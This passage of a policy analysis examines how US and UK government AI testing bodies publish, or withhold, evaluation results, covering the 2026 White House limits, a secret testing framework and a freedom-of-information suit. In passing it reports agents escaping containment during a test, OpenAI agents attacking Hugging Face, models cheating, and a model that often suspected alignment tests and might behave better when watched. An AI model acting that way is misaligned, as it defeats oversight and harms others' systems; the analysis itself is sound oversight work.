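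The public does get some results for American models indirectly. In its GLM-5.2 report, the center named the American models it used for comparison. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38%. The center had turned off the system-level safeguards around these models, which ordinary customers can't do. So it can publish named results that depend on privileged access, at least when they make the American models look more capable than a Chinese rival. It also named several OpenAI models in its 2025 study of cheating.

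It hasn't been consistent about this. The Kimi K3 assessment mostly gives averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". It reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated attack on a company network in earlier tests, but it doesn't name them. A company choosing a model for its staff might want the names, but criminals would want them too.

American models also look safer in these reports than they might in a separate evaluation. An 8% response rate to malicious requests seems low next to DeepSeek's 94%. In a report on American models alone, readers would probably ask which model was worst, which requests it answered and whether the developer had fixed the problem.

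### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI's policy is to keep some of its methods and objectives secret, but it still has a lot of room to publish results and seems to decide case by case. In 2024 it published scores for Sonnet and o1 on hacking and software tasks but kept its biology findings private. In July 2026 it published a study of cheating that named models from OpenAI and Anthropic and reported behavior unflattering to both companies. It also published an account of its own failure to contain agents during a test.

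It is less clear what a developer may ask the institute to remove. Isaac and Larter announced that Google DeepMind and UK AISI would produce joint reports and publications, but they didn't explain who approves a draft or how long either side can delay it. These details matter most when the partners disagree. Suppose a joint experiment on monitoring found that Gemini's written reasoning left out the decisive step in a third of cases. Google could fairly ask UK AISI to remove details of Gemini's training. It might also argue that the figure is confidential, because the experiment used access that no rival has.

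Universities have long had this problem with companies that pay for research. Their contracts often give the company a month or two to look for confidential information and patentable inventions, after which the researchers can publish. A university that lets the sponsor veto a conclusion risks its reputation. UK AISI would do well to publish a similar rule and apply it to every developer. The rule could let a company remove trade secrets and working attack instructions, but not a score or the institute's judgment of it. Companies would then know the terms before they handed over a model, and readers would know what kinds of information a report might omit.

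### The dispute over company influence

*Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI safety, or just let it write the rules?*, an early article by Schwartz on OpenAI's promise to share future models with the US center, warned that the company's lobbying could undermine the purpose of such an institute. The more specific objection to the current system of publication is that if a company writes the only public account of a government test, it can choose which findings people hear about, and the government's name makes its account more convincing.

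A company's account of the findings can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose an institute reports 20 flaws and the company repairs 12. The company then describes five of the repairs in a blog post and thanks the institute for its help. Readers will probably conclude that the company fixes whatever the government finds, although it left eight flaws open.

One reply is that a developer has to fix a security flaw before anyone describes it. This is clearly right for the details of an attack. If OpenAI or the center had published the method for hijacking ChatGPT Agent on the day the center found it, criminals could have used it against people who were logged in to their email.

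But this justifies only a delay in publication. OpenAI repaired the flaw in one business day. It dates the collaboration to July 2025, so if the center reported the attack that month, roughly six weeks or more passed between the repair and the company's post. Some of that time may have gone into checking for related flaws or agreeing on the text, and six weeks is not unreasonable. The software industry limits such delays by setting deadlines. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes, and the deadline also gives the maker a reason to hurry.

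That approach doesn't fit AI safeguards perfectly, because a developer may never be able to rule out every jailbreak. But an institute can publish how often an attack works without publishing the attack, as the center did for DeepSeek. The center also published figures for GLM-5.2's weaknesses, even though anyone could download the model and its developer couldn't patch the copies people already had. If it was acceptable to publish rates in that case, the need to fix flaws first doesn't explain why the public sees so few rates for American models, whose developers can update them at any time.

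The stronger reply is that the center needs to offer confidentiality to get access. DeepSeek's weights are public, so the center can embarrass the company without losing access to its models. But the center depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for helpful-only models and early versions, and either company could provide less next time. The government may also learn more from 40 confidential tests than from five public ones, and it can act on what it learns without telling anyone.

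Recent events in Britain give this argument some support. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release tests weeks after the institute had reported its containment failure, though the failure itself would worry a developer more than the report. According to Ticong, the decision caused concern in the British government, but the Cabinet Office said the institute still works closely with Anthropic. Staff at any institute that depends on voluntary access would notice the order of events and might write their next report more cautiously.

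Companies also seem willing to grant access while accepting a fair amount of publicity, at least for results that don't help an attacker. According to the 2024 report on Sonnet, public jailbreaks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic still gave the institutes deeper access the following year and later renegotiated its American agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept working with UK AISI after it published unflattering results about their models.

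The objection is strongest for the US center, which has published almost no separate evaluations of American models since 2024. It is weaker for UK AISI, which publishes some unwelcome findings itself. Companies aren't solely responsible for the lack of published results, because the government has its own reasons for secrecy, including limits the White House set in 2026.

The center could improve matters by releasing a one-page notice on each American model it tests, a few months after launch. The notice would give the dates, the access the center had, the subjects it tested and whether any serious weakness remained unfixed, without publishing any attack. Some developers might respond by offering less access, so the center would do better to agree on the form of the notice before a test, when neither side knows the result. The developer could have 30 days to check the notice for proprietary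 information, as a consortium member does under clause 4.5.

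## Government limits on publication in 2026

Until June 2026, the US center, as a civilian office, could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Over the following months, the White House took more control of how the government tests American models and what it publishes about them. Orders, web pages and court papers document some of these steps, but the only evidence for others comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

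| 2026 | On record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Chris Fall replaces Collin Burns, who had been director for four days | The White House asked Burns to resign |
| May | The Commerce Department removes its announcement of new testing agreements | White House officials ordered the removal |
| June | Trump signs an order on testing advanced models | Officials tell the center to stop publishing model assessments |
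| July | The center publishes assessments of two Chinese models | None |
| August | Fall's resignation becomes public, and the head of NIST fills in | The White House has finished its testing framework but won't publish it |
| September | Developers sign a voluntary accord with the White House | None |
| October | The government refuses to release the framework | Three senior officials at the center will move to the White House |
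| November | The center still has no permanent director | Its staff answer informally to a White House office |

### From April to the June order

Losing Burns didn't immediately change what the center could publish. Under Fall it put out its full report on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May.

That same month, the White House began to interfere with the center's announcements. The center had just announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI when the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal, in a story that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The removal hid little, because Tom's Hardware and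 others had already reported the agreements. The White House was writing an executive order on the same subject, so it may have wanted to speak first.

Trump put off a signing ceremony in May because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien of the Associated Press reported. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the most sensitive decisions to security officials. Under the order, the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA design a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026).

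Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 60, and a new model completes 64. The NSA's director would designate the model, and its developer could give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access. Selected "trusted partners", perhaps including a company that makes hospital software, could then use the model to find and repair flaws before its public release. The public would not learn the score or the threshold.

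Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, according to the Journal's sources. The White House also published a national security memo that week. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center.

### The reported halt

About a week after the signing, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. The center was still testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman asked about the story neither confirmed nor denied the halt, but said the administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

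Transformer reported the halt again in July, and members of Congress asked in August why the center's reports had stopped. These accounts make it likely that officials gave some such instruction, but it isn't public, so its exact scope and duration are unclear.

Transformer judged that the center's evaluations also had little influence on that month's biggest decision about AI models, the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It attributed the outcome to a contest among senior officials and business leaders. The center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. When the government lifted the controls, the public learned from Anthropic what the center's researchers thought of the repaired safeguards.

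### How the GLM-5.2 report came out after the halt

The center's website seems to contradict the reported halt, because it carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. The center finished the assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to CAISI (2026). The report's cover is dated July 8, but its text gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17, 2026", which supports the later release date and suggests that someone was still editing the report that day.

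The center published the report about five weeks after the Journal's story. Six days later, the center and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

The most likely explanation is that the halt applied mainly to American models, or that officials made an exception for Chinese ones. The June order covers models that developers submit before release, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.2. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had also asked the center to evaluate Chinese models. But the Journal described the halt as covering the center's "model assessments" in general, so officials may have approved these two reports individually or relaxed the instruction in July.

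Officials evidently weren't trying to suppress every result about hacking. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, had caused alarm in Washington. Yet the center included that model's hacking scores in the GLM-5.2 report for comparison. Of 285 difficult security challenges, Mythos Preview solved 66%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and GLM-5.2 solved 39%.

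Overall, the center found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. At hacking, it was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of automated hijacking attacks than the other open-weight models the center tested, but fewer than the American closed models did.

The longer pause in publication seems to have begun after July 23. In late November, the newest model assessment listed under news and updates on the center's page was still that of GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence, because the page also omits the Kimi K3 assessment. But *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8 carried by ABC News, also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

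The government has continued to publish methods but apparently no new assessments of particular models. In October NIST and two security agencies issued advice on agents that escape their limits, drawing on the center's experience, and Scale AI released the chemistry benchmark it had built with the center. In November NIST published its draft guide to measuring uplift.

The change in leadership may have contributed. Fall had resigned by August, about three months after taking the job, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to head NIST. No public evidence links Fall's departure to the limits on publication, but a temporary director who also runs NIST is in a poor position to argue with the White House over a report.

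### The framework that the White House kept private

The June order gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. On August 3 a White House official said they had finished by the deadline, but wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework is supposed to cover which trusted partners get early access and set rules for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property while the government has access to a model.

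These rules would settle several questions that the center's own agreements leave open. For example, a developer's engineers would want to know who in government can use a helpful-only model, whether those users may discuss it with another agency, and what happens to the test records afterwards. Outsiders would want to know whether the government may publish anything.

Developers learned far more about the framework than the public did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On August 4, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a meeting in Washington to review the text, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini's sources called the text the "current draft", so companies may still have been able to suggest changes.

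The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. The White House official seemed to accept this, telling Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". More than a month later, the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The freedom of information dispute

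The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued for a faster answer on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that the information could be out of date within weeks, because each new model might go through the secret review before a court ruled. The group also stressed that it wasn't asking for classified information such as the benchmark.

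In mid-September it narrowed the request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the program's legal authority, and the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE. The White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse, in July so that government and industry could coordinate repairs to software flaws. The government agreed in September to produce documents but then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

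Cairncross's office issued the refusal on October 30 on behalf of all four agencies in the case. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It also supplied an index describing each record and the legal exemptions it claimed, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security; cybersecurity law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
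| Draft of the executive order, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

In the index, the framework's text is dated July 31, but the messages naming trusted partners begin on June 25. The government was therefore approving customers for early access at least five weeks before it finished the rules. At least some of those decisions probably concerned Mythos 5, which the government at first allowed back only for a limited group of trusted partners.

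The government seems to have a good argument for withholding the partners' names. It says the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Thieves could also use a list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model to choose where to try to steal a login.

The government's case for withholding the entire framework looks weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August the White House official spoke as if the framework wasn't classified. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone has asked for it, but only under tighter procedures. Cairncross's office also wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", a surprising claim about all seven pages of a document that it has discussed with companies.

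The cybersecurity law it cites, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects information that companies share with the government about threats and defenses. If a bank reports the address of a server attacking it, the government doesn't have to release the report. It isn't obvious that a set of rules officials wrote themselves is the same kind of information.

The exemption for internal deliberation has a similar problem. It lets officials argue about a draft in private, but courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide policies they have adopted. Sharing the text with companies also weakens the claim that it is internal. The government could answer that the framework was still a draft, or rely on the separate privilege for communications with the president. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

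Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public would learn little about particular models. The group didn't sue NIST, and it asked only for the rules and the names of participants. The public might learn that the government gets a model for 30 days and must then delete its copy, but not what testers found.

### The September accord and the center's reporting line

In late September, leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep their AI tools from accidentally breaking into other systems. In November, the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies.

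It isn't yet clear who will see the auditors' findings. On October 12 Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, suggested that auditors could report to corporate boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Kupor said the government wouldn't just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. A board has little reason to publish a critical audit unless a rule requires it. Public companies also pay their own financial auditors, but investors can read those auditors' opinion of the accounts.

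Kupor is one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on October 4. The others are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. The group has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), but it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which runs the only US office with several years' experience testing developers' unreleased models.

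The center may now be working for the White House too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters had cited a report that three senior officials would move there. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources. Officially, the center is still part of NIST, which still describes its relationship with the White House science office as coordination.

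According to ABC News, some people think closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Its staff might also have more influence over decisions like the June export controls if they worked near the officials making them.

Critics fear that officials might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes such interference harder to detect. If the head of NIST refused to publish a report on an American model, a congressional committee could ask why, but there might be no record of a decision if a White House aide suggested by phone that the report could wait.

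### The arguments over secrecy

Publishing some of this information could be dangerous. For example, a model might find 300 unknown flaws in the software that runs water pumps, and engineers might need four months to fix them. During those months, criminals would learn where to look from even a short report that the model is unusually good at attacking water systems.

The government also has a good reason to classify the benchmark. Hickok acknowledged that if foreign hackers knew which attacks it included, they could work out which ones the government can't detect. A developer that knew the threshold could also train a model to score just below it, but the order allows officials to share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", so the companies with the most reason to avoid it may know what it is.

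The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives a more modest defense of the framework's secrecy. It argues that the public isn't missing a reliable verdict, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. It says the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. That may well be why officials wanted the framework, but it is a less convincing reason to hide the procedure, because a foreign government would learn very little from knowing how long American officials may keep a model.

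Outside researchers mostly object to the extent of the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country couldn't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that evaluation exists partly to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. If outsiders can't see how the government reached that opinion, people may suspect that a company passed because of its political connections, or failed for lack of them. The government could instead withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

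Protect Democracy points to a case where faster disclosure worked. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and within about six weeks OpenAI had published a 37-page technical account. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 agents had taken part. Other developers could use these reports to check their own test environments, but they couldn't find out whether the government's framework tests for the same failure.

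The Hugging Face case is an imperfect comparison because OpenAI could close the gaps in its own systems before publishing. The government may need longer to publish, since it may be dealing with flaws in software that thousands of organizations use.

Hickok notes that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. A short annual report could list how many models the government reviewed, how many crossed the threshold and how long each review took. This would let lawmakers judge whether the program was working without giving hackers anything they could use.

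Developers' views are harder to establish. The Journal reported that OpenAI and other companies had talked to officials about preserving the center's power. In a policy blueprint published the same week as the June order, OpenAI asked for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies.

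The blueprint came out a month before the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI evidently had other reasons to want a strong center, though its later requests might have been an attempt to limit the damage from the attack. The company may have preferred testers it already knew to intelligence officials who might delay its releases. Some White House advisers also worried about delays, including the investor David Sacks, who warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation.

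OpenAI's reported statements in support of the center concern its funding, duties and expertise, not whether it should publish. A developer could sincerely want a capable government tester and still be relieved that the tester's reports stay private.

### UK AISI's budget and December reports

The center has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer, made up of its usual $10 million allocation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at a little under $90 million, almost six times as much. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

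According to Transformer, OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none that the US center found. Secrecy may partly explain the absence of US findings, since a developer may not be free to describe what government testers told it.

With $15 million, the center can test fewer models than UK AISI can, but a lack of money doesn't explain why it stopped publishing assessments. It finished a 21-page report on GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release, which shows that it can write up the models it does test.

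On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published a detailed result on two leading American models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

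UK AISI also disclosed that an error in its setup had given the models more access at the start than it intended. The network had no active defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. The results suggest that the models are very good at hacking, but they don't show that an ordinary customer could use them to take over a well-defended network for $168.

This report is close to what critics want from the American government. It names the models and explains the conditions, so readers can judge how far to trust the result. It also covers hacking, which the June order treats as the most sensitive subject.

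That month UK AISI also published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test. This is awkward for Anthropic because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The paper also shows that UK AISI had regained some early access to Anthropic's models after missing the pre-release test of Mythos 5.1.

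Britain's example also suggests that an institute can publish even when it is close to political leaders. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. For the US center, a clear rule about who can block a report, and for how long, may matter more than its position within government.

### Bills to give the center a legal basis

In the last week of June, the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center's existing duties into law and raise its authorized funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule prevented them from going above $20 million. They also want a study of whether the center should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department.

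Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the more ambitious Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST, and have it license the firms that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. By July the two representatives still hadn't introduced the full bill, and a dispute over limits on state AI laws had made it unlikely to pass. They were trying to pass parts of it separately.

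Neither proposal had become law by July. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced in the next Congress to be considered again.

A law would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the center, and more stable funding might help it keep staff. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that with $20 million it could do "a little bit better, and a little bit more". But the White House could still ask a center with a legal basis to hold back a report. If Congress wants the public to see the results, it could require the center to publish a summary of every assessment within, say, six months, and to tell the relevant committees in writing whenever an official asks for a longer delay.
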